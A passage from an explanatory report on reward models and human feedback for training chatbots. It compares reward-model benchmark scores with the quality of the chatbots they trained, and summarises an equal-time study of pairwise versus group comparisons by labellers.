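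The tests also measured success in different ways, and a good reward model doesn't always train a good chatbot. Wang and colleagues (2025) used three reward models to train the same chatbot, which began with a score of 62.4 on Arena-Hard.

| Reward model | Its score on RM-Bench | The trained chatbot's score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on multilingual preferences | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| Trained on English preferences | 79.9 | 87.0 |
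| NVIDIA's combined model from 2024 | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest score trained the weakest of the three chatbots. The English reward model was more biased toward long answers, and the AI judge behind Arena-Hard may have a similar bias, so the chatbot scores are imperfect too. Still, the near tie between ratings and preferences in 2024 was between reward models, and the chatbots they would train could differ in quality.

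None of the four tests gave each kind of feedback the same amount of human time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did so for two ways of comparing simulated behaviours. Ten specialists spent 21 minutes choosing between pairs and 21 minutes using a tool to compare whole groups. Comparing groups led to better behaviour in seven of ten sessions, but a result at least this strong would occur 17% of the time if the two methods were equally good. A company that pays its labellers by the hour needs a larger equal-time test that compares pairwise choices with ratings, marked passages and remarks.
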